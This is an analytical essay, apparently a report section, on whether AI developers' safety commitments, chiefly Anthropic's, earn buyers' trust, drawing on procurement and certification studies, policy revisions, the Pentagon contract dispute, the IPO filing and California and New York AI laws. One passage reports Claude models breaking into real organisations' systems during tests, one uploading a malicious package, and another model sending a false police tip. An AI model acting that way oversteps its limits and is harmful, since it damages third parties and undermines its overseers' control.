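The ISO studies concern how well a company runs its own processes. Flammer (2018), in *Competing for government procurement contracts*, tested whether buyers reward a company for how it treats other people, which is closer to the claim about Anthropic. The sample was listed US companies from 1992 to 2013, with 27,062 yearly observations. An independent investment adviser rated each company's treatment of employees, customers, communities and the environment, and Flammer counted the strengths the adviser found.

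One additional strength on this index was associated with 8.8% more in federal contracts the following year, or about $3.4 million for a company with the sample average of $39 million in contracts. Flammer compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for factors including size, profitability and political donations.

Better management, for example, might still both improve a company's social record and help it win contracts. To deal with this, Flammer used laws in five states that allowed directors to consider the interests of employees, communities and others besides shareholders. The laws raised companies' scores by about a quarter of a point compared with similar companies elsewhere. Using only the differences in scores that came from the laws, Flammer estimated an effect of 7.5% per point.

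This works only if the laws affected federal contracts solely through social responsibility. But the laws also gave directors more freedom to resist takeovers, which might have helped companies plan for long government projects. The exact percentage is also uncertain because many companies win no contracts in a given year, and the formula Flammer used to include them combines winning a first contract with winning bigger ones. Measuring contracts in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the percentage.

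The pattern across contract types is more informative than the overall figure. The table shows the estimated increase for each extra point on the index.

| Comparison | Larger effect | Smaller effect (not statistically significant) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's history with the government | Newer suppliers: 8.4% | Long-standing suppliers: 2.3% |
| Competition in the supplier's industry | More competitive: 9.4% | Less competitive: 3.6% |
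| Length of contract | Several years: 6.3% | One year: 2.5% |
| Method of payment | Costs plus a fee: 6.5% | Fixed price: 2.3% |
| Buyer | Other agencies: 7.1% | Defense Department: 1.7% |

The effect was strongest where officials knew least about a supplier or had most to fear from a dishonest one. It was stronger for contracts that reimburse a company's costs and add a fee, because the company can inflate those costs. It was weaker when the agency had worked with the company for ten years and could judge it by its record. It was also weaker for companies with accounting scandals, as we would expect if officials were treating social responsibility as evidence of honesty.

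Officials responded more to a company's treatment of communities and the environment than to its treatment of employees and customers. Flammer's explanation is that a company has less to gain from treating communities and the environment well, so doing so is better evidence of its character. This is the closest support in these studies for the idea that a hospital might trust Anthropic more for refusing to allow uses that would harm strangers.

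The Defense Department was the exception. Flammer offers several reasons, including political pressure on its purchases, the small number of weapons makers and the apparent mismatch between social responsibility and making missiles. Companies that made more political donations tended to win more defence contracts, but not more contracts from other agencies. Even before 2026, these data gave AI developers little reason to hope that their principles would impress the Pentagon.

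The study measured companies' records as outside raters saw them, but what companies say about themselves may also influence buyers. *CSR Communication and Firms' Ability to Win Public Procurement Contracts* (Kaddouri and Saussier, 2021) found that, among large listed French companies from 2007 to 2015, those that communicated more about social responsibility went on to win more public contracts. Public buyers were right to take this communication into account if the companies also behaved better, but otherwise they were rewarding good publicity.

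### Paying for other people's welfare

Government officials spend public money, and most of these studies can't isolate the price of responsibility. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira could isolate it in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015) because they varied labels and prices in 26 American grocery stores. The Fair Trade label certifies that growers received certain minimum terms. It mainly benefits those growers and doesn't improve the taste, so it resembles safety for third parties more than safety for the buyer.

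The researchers put either the Fair Trade label or a generic placebo label on the stores' two most popular bulk coffees. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. They then raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%, as shoppers switched to unlabelled coffee.

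At the higher prices, the store therefore took in about 8% more from the expensive coffee and about 24% less from the cheap one (1.09 × 0.70 = 0.76). Some people will pay for a benefit to strangers, but a seller that charges everyone for it can lose more revenue than it gains.

A shopper who pays a little more for coffee can simply enjoy having done so, but a hospital's procurement officer is spending the hospital's money and may have to justify using it to reduce the risk of a cyberattack on somebody else. Small founder-run firms probably resemble the shoppers more than banks do.

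Erlei and colleagues summarise similar evidence from other consumer markets. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, customers moved towards the cleaner ones and hygiene improved. Public report cards on health care also influenced patients' choices, but gave some providers a reason to avoid high-risk patients who might lower their scores. An AI developer might similarly avoid testing its model on the hardest cases if buyers compared only the published results.

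### When weak firms join

A standard can fail even when companies adopt it enthusiastically. The main association of US chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1989, after the deadly gas leak at Bhopal in India had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members promised to follow environmental and safety principles. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies.

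Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join the programme. Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme had no explicit penalties for companies that fell short, so a heavy polluter could benefit from the association's reputation without spending much on cleaner plants.

Firms with poor records may join first because they have more to gain. Suppose membership costs any company $5 million a year. A company with a clean record gains only $3 million from joining, since customers already trust it, while a company with a poor record gains $10 million, so only the second joins. In the usual signalling model, both kinds of firm gain the same amount when buyers see the signal. If the firm with the poor record gains more, and the signal costs both the same, buyers should treat membership as a mild warning.

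In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman studied websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that did little to verify that they deserved it. Using separate data on websites' safety, he found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites.

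A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites that carried it were slightly safer than others. Both seals offered visitors the same kind of reassurance, so the requirements probably explain the difference. Visitors could not have told from the logo alone which seal to believe.

Nearly all the leading AI developers have published safety policies, whereas many chemical companies stayed out of Responsible Care and most websites had no seal. These two cases therefore don't imply that the AI companies with policies are the worst ones. But a company can easily adopt a policy when it writes the rules itself and faces no penalty for breaking them. Such a policy gives buyers no more reason to trust the company than a TRUSTe seal gave visitors to trust a website.

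### Should a company talk about safety at all?

A company might lose customers by advertising its reputation for safety, even if it deserves that reputation. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that when Amodei presents Anthropic as the safe AI company, he reminds people that AI might be dangerous.

Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, because these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am ignored the taboo in the 1980s and advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

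Popp's research documents what advertisers believed, but it doesn't measure how many tickets a safety advertisement would have sold or lost. Pan Am's experience illustrates a different danger, that a company which boasts about its security looks worse after an attack than one that kept quiet. That danger also gives the company a stronger reason to be careful, as in Klein and Leffler's account of reputation.

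Gioino also cites polls in which Americans express growing distrust of AI. The polls don't show that warnings from chief executives caused the distrust. Amodei blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, though that explanation serves his interests.

Talking about danger could hurt the industry and still help the company that does it. If Amodei's warnings shrank the market for AI by 2% but raised Anthropic's share of it from 40% to 42%, Anthropic's sales would rise by about 3% and its rivals' would fall by about 5%. Airlines were less likely to gain this way, because travellers could assume that any licensed airline met the government's safety rules, and an airline with a slightly better record would have struggled to prove it. Governments impose far fewer safety rules on AI developers, so one company has more room to be visibly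 better.

The comparison also fits consumers better than regulated buyers. A nervous passenger can avoid thinking about crashes, but a bank's risk department has to think about what might go wrong with a new system. A supplier that mentions risk won't alarm the department, which may well distrust one that never does. This is a problem for Anthropic because the same public statements reach both audiences.

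### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Visible standards brought in the most business when buyers couldn't easily judge a supplier for themselves. A bank choosing its first AI supplier is in roughly the same position as a federal agency with a new contractor. In Flammer's data, the benefit faded as the agency and contractor got to know each other. Standards for reliability should lose their benefit in the same way, because a bank observes reliability every day. The benefit might last longer for standards on preventing rare disasters, which a bank can't judge from experience.

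Weak firms must also find the standard hard to meet. An ISO certificate requires an outside audit, while Responsible Care and TRUSTe let companies in too easily. Most published AI safety policies are closer to Responsible Care and TRUSTe. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms would be harder for a weak firm to match because it exposed the company to a serious penalty, but it covers only two uses of Claude, and few customers wanted Claude for either.

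A standard brings in little extra business once every competitor has it. The coffee label worked when unlabelled coffee was sold beside it, and social responsibility helped most in competitive industries, where bidders needed some way to stand out. AI is also competitive, but most large developers already have safety policies, and OpenAI announced limits on military use similar to Anthropic's.

Whom the standard protects also matters. Zou's respondents highly valued protection for their own conversations, which fits regulated firms' demand for control over their data. Evidence that buyers reward companies for treating strangers well comes from coffee shoppers and federal agencies. The agencies were responding to ratings of a company's whole social record, which is a much broader basis for trust than one dispute, even an expensive one.

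Where these conditions held, sellers usually gained more business. Only the coffee experiment tested a higher price directly, and it succeeded for one of two products. An AI company with a credible standard should therefore expect to win more contracts before it can charge more. Many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so even a small premium might cost Anthropic more in lost usage than it earned.

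## How can genuine governance be told from reputational positioning?

Reputational positioning means presenting a company as safe for commercial advantage, whether or not its conduct matches. As long as buyers, recruits and investors reward AI companies for seeming careful, a company that cares about safety and one that cares only about profit will behave in much the same way. Both will publish a safety policy, pay for research and occasionally turn a customer down, so an outsider such as a bank can't tell which company's governance is genuine. They act differently only when keeping a safety rule costs more than the reputation for keeping it is worth.

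Such occasions are rare. A company can also see one coming and change the rule first, so that it never has to break it.

### Does a buyer need to know the motive?

A hospital pays a supplier for its conduct. If the supplier protects patient records for the whole contract, the hospital gets what it paid for, even if the supplier does so only because a leak would ruin its business.

The supplier's motive matters because it helps the hospital predict what the supplier will do if circumstances change. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 20% chance that one of the supplier's safety rules becomes expensive to keep. The first time this happens, a sincere supplier has a 10% chance of breaking the rule and a calculating one has an 80% chance. Over a one-year contract, the chance of a broken rule is 2% with the sincere supplier and 16% with the calculating one. Over three years, it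 is about 5% and 39%. If a broken rule costs the hospital $5 million, choosing the sincere supplier saves it an average of $700,000 over one year and about $1.7 million over three. A buyer that can leave after a few months can mostly ignore its supplier's motives.

Sincerity doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its rules, though. A company that wants to prevent harm may drop a rule it decides no longer helps, while a calculating one might keep the same rule for years because customers have noticed it. So the hospital needs to predict whether each supplier will keep a rule that becomes inconvenient, which is a narrower question than whether its executives mean well.

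To tell genuine governance from reputational positioning, a buyer can look at whether a company keeps its commitments when they become expensive, how cheaply a less careful rival could copy them, and whether the company has done what it promised.

### Does the commitment survive when it becomes expensive?

Before Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, the policy contained a promise that could have become extremely expensive. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic would have had to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still repeated the underlying commitment nine months before Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral pause.

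One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that a model was low-risk. But passing such tests doesn't prove that a model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models came out before such studies finished.

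Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements alone. In May 2025 it had introduced the policy's third level of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, at what it considered a reasonable cost. For the higher levels, it cited a report by the think tank RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the world's most capable hacking organisations was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be ready to help by then, but policymakers had turned to competitiveness and economic growth.

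Either kind of company could have given these reasons. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could afford and dropped the promise that might have stopped it from training new models, as a calculating company would have done. Keeping that promise could have been very costly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and models less than six months old brought in over 80% of it, or more than $13 billion. During a long pause, customers would still have bought older models, but rivals with newer ones would have taken a growing share. The Pentagon agreement was worth much less, at most $100 million a year, though the government's response to Anthropic's refusal put far more at risk.

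Anthropic's argument about its rivals is hard to reconcile with its refusal of the Pentagon's terms two days later. It dropped its commitment to pause partly because less careful developers would carry on regardless. The same argument would have justified accepting the Pentagon's terms, since another supplier could take over the work, and OpenAI agreed to do so almost at once. Anthropic could answer that a pause would end its influence over how the most advanced models develop, whereas losing one customer would not. It may also believe that a company shouldn't do some things even if another company will.

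Anthropic made the change openly, which counts slightly in its favour. A company that cared only about appearances could have kept the well-known promise and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions this option and rejects it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. But it presents the change as a restructuring and never uses the word "pause" in the announcement.

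Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, was harsher, saying Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. But if the policy was mainly marketing, it is a little odd that Anthropic dropped it publicly in the same week its dispute with the Pentagon was making headlines. Her other criticism matters more to an ordinary buyer. She thinks the policy has always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the everyday errors and misuse of current chatbots.

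Anthropic replaced the pause mostly with promises to publish information. It sets out goals for security and safety research in a roadmap, calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions, although Anthropic's models did not yet require such a review when the policy took effect. These promises are easy to check, so Anthropic will probably keep them, but publishing a report doesn't prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model.

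The new text has also changed repeatedly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April 2 and July 8, so none of the versions from 3.0 to 3.3 lasted seven weeks. Anthropic describes the policy as a living document, and revisions can tighten it as well as loosen it. Still, a hospital signing a three-year contract can't count on the version it read staying in force.

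The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns that when developers loosen their commitments, AI development speeds up, which gives them all a reason to loosen their commitments further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic's promise to delay now depends on its having a significant lead. To judge how long such a promise will last, a buyer therefore has to predict what OpenAI, Google and xAI will do, as well as Anthropic.

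### Could a less careful rival copy it?

A written restriction is easy to copy. When OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, it said it had protected the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and blacklisted Anthropic, so either the terms differed in some important way or the Pentagon objected to something besides them.

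The contract language that OpenAI has published shows that the terms did differ.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful uses | Refused to allow all of them | Allows "all lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
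| Supplier's means of checking | Can't see prompts or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it | Runs its own filters on a cloud service, with security-cleared staff involved |

Anthropic's restrictions could forbid something that the law allows, whereas the Pentagon wanted "all lawful use", which Mowshowitz calls a highly unusual demand in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. OpenAI's clause on weapons forbids only what some law or policy already forbids, so it wouldn't cover a weapon that Pentagon policy allowed to operate without human control. OpenAI replies that later changes wouldn't weaken the contract because it refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published language supports this only in part, because it gives a date for one directive, on testing such weapons, but not for the law or policy that determines when a human must be in control.

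The surveillance terms changed soon after OpenAI announced the deal. The original language barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, which suggests the first version left room for doubt.

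OpenAI has a stronger case on enforcement, because it can look for forbidden uses itself. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon, which the agreement doesn't allow. But a model on a distant server could in principle choose targets over a network connection, so the argument isn't conclusive. Even so, a weaker promise may protect people better than a stronger one if the supplier can check only the weaker one.

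A bank officer who read only the headlines in early March would have concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had the same limits, so a buyer can learn very little from the announced limits. Anthropic accepted a blacklisting to keep its limits. OpenAI never had to make that choice, so this difference isn't evidence that it is careless. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company.

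Anthropic's own position on military work has changed too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all previously banned military applications but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral also sought defence partners during this period. The two restrictions Anthropic defended are what remains of a much broader ban. A company could give up a ban one part at a time and still win praise for defending the last part, so a buyer should compare today's rules with those of several years ago.

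The French developer Mistral, which came last in the index, rejects the idea that a supplier should set such rules. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it argues that customers who download its models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide privately what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. A bank with a strong engineering team might agree, since it controls the model itself and has little reason to pay for its supplier's principles.

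Copying safety commitments can be good for the public even though it makes them less informative as signals. Anthropic hoped its scaling policy would start a "race to the top", and counts as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. A company that wants both to spread good practices and to profit from being different has to keep finding practices its rivals haven't adopted yet.

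### Does the company do what it promised?

The most systematic check on AI companies' promises covers the eight commitments they made to the White House, mostly in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides these into 30 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts or has a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers gave each of 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on every indicator.

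OpenAI came first with 83%, the equivalent of 25 of the 30 indicators. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Anthropic, the company best known for safety, was among the six highest scorers, all of which got at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies, not including Anthropic, scored zero.

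These scores measure what companies disclose, and a company may behave better or worse than its disclosures suggest. A 1 means the researchers found enough evidence in the company's own documents, and a 0 means they didn't. They ignored leaks and press reports, so a company that broke a promise could still score well if its documents claimed otherwise. A company with excellent security might score badly because it didn't want to describe its defences to hackers. The researchers considered it fair to rely on companies' own publications because every company can improve its score by publishing more, but that should also help companies skilled at reputational positioning score well.

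The evidence also stops at the end of 2024, before most of the events that made Anthropic's reputation a commercial issue. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded OpenAI ahead in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. Neither source shows that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals on every measure of safety.

Anthropic's disclosures about its tests are more revealing than its scores. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, it reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*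 (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

The incidents show a failure to keep dangerous tests away from real systems, a basic precaution that a careful developer should be good at. But they barely distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, because Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. If careful and careless developers are about equally likely to have such an accident, it shouldn't much change a buyer's estimate of how careful a developer is.

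How a company responds may be more informative. Anthropic published its findings, including the judgment that its own models had misbehaved. After further unintended actions on real websites, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It responded more slowly after Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Such a delay should matter to a hospital, because the 60-day limit for reporting a breach of patient records starts only once the supplier discovers the breach.

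Buyers also have to avoid punishing honesty. Suppose two suppliers each have ten incidents a year, and one reports eight while the other reports two. A buyer that simply picks the lower reported number will choose the second supplier, and both suppliers will learn to report less. The buyer would do better to ask how each supplier found its incidents, how long this took and what it changed afterwards.

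Staff departures can also be informative. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in September that he was resigning from Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. One resignation is weak evidence about a large company, and colleagues who disagree with Coxon have less reason to announce their views. A steady loss of safety staff who left for rivals or without another job would be more worrying, especially if they gave up valuable shares.

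### How should a buyer combine the evidence?

A buyer can weigh a refusal and a retreat together using Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank initially sees a 30% chance that a supplier will keep its safety rules when they become expensive. A supplier that would keep them has a 60% chance of refusing a demand like the Pentagon's, compared with 20% for any other supplier.

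Among 100 such suppliers, 30 would be rule-keepers, and 18 of them would refuse. Of the other 70, 14 would refuse. The 18 rule-keepers make up 56% of the 32 that refuse, so a refusal raises the bank's estimate from 0.3 to 0.56.

Now suppose the same supplier drops an important safety promise, which a rule-keeper has a 15% chance of doing and any other supplier a 45% chance. Of the 18 rule-keepers that refused, an average of 2.7 would also drop a promise, compared with 6.3 of the 14 others. Only 30% of the suppliers that both refused and dropped a promise are rule-keepers, so the bank's estimate returns to 0.3. The result is the same if the dropped promise comes first, as it did at Anthropic.

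The two events cancel out only because the example makes them equally informative. The next table gives the bank's final estimate under other assumptions.

| How many times likelier a refusal is from a rule-keeper | How many times likelier a retreat is from the other kind | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.39 |

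Someone who accepts Anthropic's reasons for revising its scaling policy will think that many rule-keepers would have done the same, and will reach an estimate near 0.46 or 0.56. However, a company that has just loosened one safety policy might have more reason to look firm about another. If this doubled a calculating company's chance of refusing the Pentagon from 20% to 40%, a refusal would be only 1.5 times as likely from a rule-keeper, and the bank's estimate would be 0.18. But a sceptic making this argument would have to show that the two decisions were connected. Anthropic must have been preparing its new scaling policy for some time, and Hegseth set his deadline only on the day it came out.

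The calculation also treats rule-keeping as a single trait, although the refusal concerned a customer contract and the retreat concerned Anthropic's own research. A hospital that mainly worries about its data terms could estimate separately how well Anthropic keeps promises to customers, counting the refusal fully and giving the retreat less weight. It would then also have to count the data-retention rule of June 2026.

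### Sincere belief, safety branding or a hard choice?

Thompson thinks Anthropic is sincere and that its sincerity is good for business. He argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety frees it to pursue its commercial interests aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. He asks why Anthropic released Fable if the underlying model was so dangerous, and why it then fought a government that was restricting dangerous AI. He finds both actions understandable given the industry's economics. AI companies have lost tens of billions of dollars on models that cheaper open ones soon imitate, so a developer can't easily afford to leave its best model unsold. Thompson thinks Anthropic is unusual in how it justifies decisions that any business might make.

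If Thompson is right, learning that Anthropic's executives are sincere wouldn't help a buyer much. People who believe that the world is safer when their company leads the industry can see almost any profitable decision as a contribution to safety, so they would drop a rule that slowed the company down and feel no conflict. The revised scaling policy fits this account well. The refusal of the Pentagon's terms fits it less well, unless Anthropic expected the government to back down or its customers and staff to reward the refusal. The 30-day retention rule also fits it less well, because it put off some of the customers Anthropic most wanted.

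Critics made a more hostile argument in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Some have commercial interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

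The statement's main charge is that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself and yet races to build it first. Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 supports this, as he describes such self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is also correct, except that the February revision wasn't quiet, since Anthropic announced it on its website. The lobbying charge is harder to assess because the statement gives no examples. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, which is different from the statement's charge that it lobbied for self-serving ones.

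Anthropic's critics don't all seem to agree about its motives. "Safety branding" suggests a marketing strategy, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good." His warning describes people who are sincere but mistaken, which is close to Thompson's view. A buyer should respond differently to each kind of company. One that uses safety as branding will be careful wherever customers can see, to protect the brand, but one convinced of its own importance may break even a visible promise if it thinks enough is at stake.

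The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge ahead of the share sale, but it had no obvious effect on investors. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion. The shares were priced at $83 and closed at $87.64 the following Monday. This is poor evidence about regulated buyers. Investors had little time to react before the sale, and someone who wants Anthropic to grow quickly might see the accusation of racing as good news.

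Anthropic argues in its defence that a company can't make AI safe if it is the only one holding back, and that public goals it can meet are better than strict ones it would eventually have to abandon. It can also point to a result of its policy, which was part of the reason it developed filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic takes the same position on slowing AI development in its S-1, where it says it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but wants any further measures to apply to the whole industry.

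The defence is reasonable as an argument about policy, but it doesn't reassure a buyer who wants to know which promises will last. If a company may drop a safety rule whenever its rivals don't follow the same rule, it can drop most of its safety rules. Anthropic could address this by stating in advance which commitments it will keep whatever its rivals do, and by making those commitments hard to change.

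### What did Anthropic tell investors?

A company's filing with the securities regulator is a useful check on its marketing because false statements in it carry legal penalties. In its S-1, Anthropic refers to its own "safety-focused positioning". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the filing also warns that the company's stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

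Businesses use "positioning" to mean how they present themselves, whether or not the presentation is true, though critics could read the word as an admission that safety is a sales strategy. The rest of the warning is conditional and doesn't quantify any cost, but it shows that Anthropic expects its reputation for safety to lose it some support as well as attract customers. According to Nolan, the company separately warned that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant" harm to its reputation even if it wins in court.

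Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it, so that Anthropic sounds like a normal business. If Anthropic used safety mainly to attract investors, the filing would be an obvious place to emphasise those sacrifices. One explanation is that Anthropic stresses caution to customers and profit to shareholders. A buyer who wants to know how the company will behave under shareholder pressure should probably give more weight to what it told shareholders.

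Similarly, all seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to charity. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. At the price of the public sale, the pledges were worth $112 billion. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the S-1 calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The timing, amounts and recipients are still undecided.

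A founder who broke such a public pledge would suffer some embarrassment but no legal penalty, so the pledges are fairly weak signals. They will become much stronger if the founders start giving the money away. Anthropic's transfer of 846.8 million shares, worth roughly $74 billion in late November, to a separate Public Benefit Fund is better evidence than a pledge because it has already happened. The founders also wouldn't lose control by giving, since Sataua explains that a founder can give away 98% of the shares held at the time of the public sale and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast.

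Even if the founders keep their pledges, a buyer can't conclude that they will be more cautious. Suppose that breaking a safety rule would raise the value of their shares by $1 billion, and that they would keep $200 million and give the rest to causes they believe in. Keeping less reduces the temptation if they care mainly about their own wealth. But a founder who thinks the other $800 million would save many lives has almost as strong a reason to raise the share price as one who plans to keep the full $1 billion, and may find breaking the rule easier to justify.

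## What would let a buyer check a safety claim?

A hospital can't observe a founder's motives, but it can ask who would find out if one of its supplier's safety claims were false, and what the supplier would then lose. Suppose a false claim is worth G to the supplier, the chance that someone exposes it is p, and exposure costs the supplier F. On average, the supplier loses money by making the claim if

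p × F > G.

Outside tests and protected whistleblowers raise p, while fines, lawsuits and contract terms raise F.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of advanced AI with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, how they manage them, or whether they follow the framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

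The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a version that required outside audits from 2030, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

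A developer can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A buyer may therefore learn of the change only after it has happened.

SB 53 helps outsiders catch broken promises because they can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog, the Midas Project, did this in February and accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputes the accusation. Employees who work on serious risks can know things that outside readers of the framework can't, and the law protects them if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general.

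New York's RAISE Act has the same rule on false statements and the same exemption. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

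The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of that amendment, makes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for checking. The department already supervises many banks and insurers. Large developers will each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs. They must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Customers can't sue under the act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the New York and California laws with one on advanced AI that Illinois has passed.

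California's and New York's AI safety laws don't cover most of what a hospital or bank wants to know. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false claim about how long a supplier keeps patient records would normally fall outside both laws. California will publish its yearly incident reports without naming the companies, so a buyer can't use them to compare suppliers.

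The laws may not cover the model a buyer uses, because both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less. If Kaplan counts operations as the laws do, including those for later fine-tuning, many of the rules don't apply to those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1 whether to change the definition.

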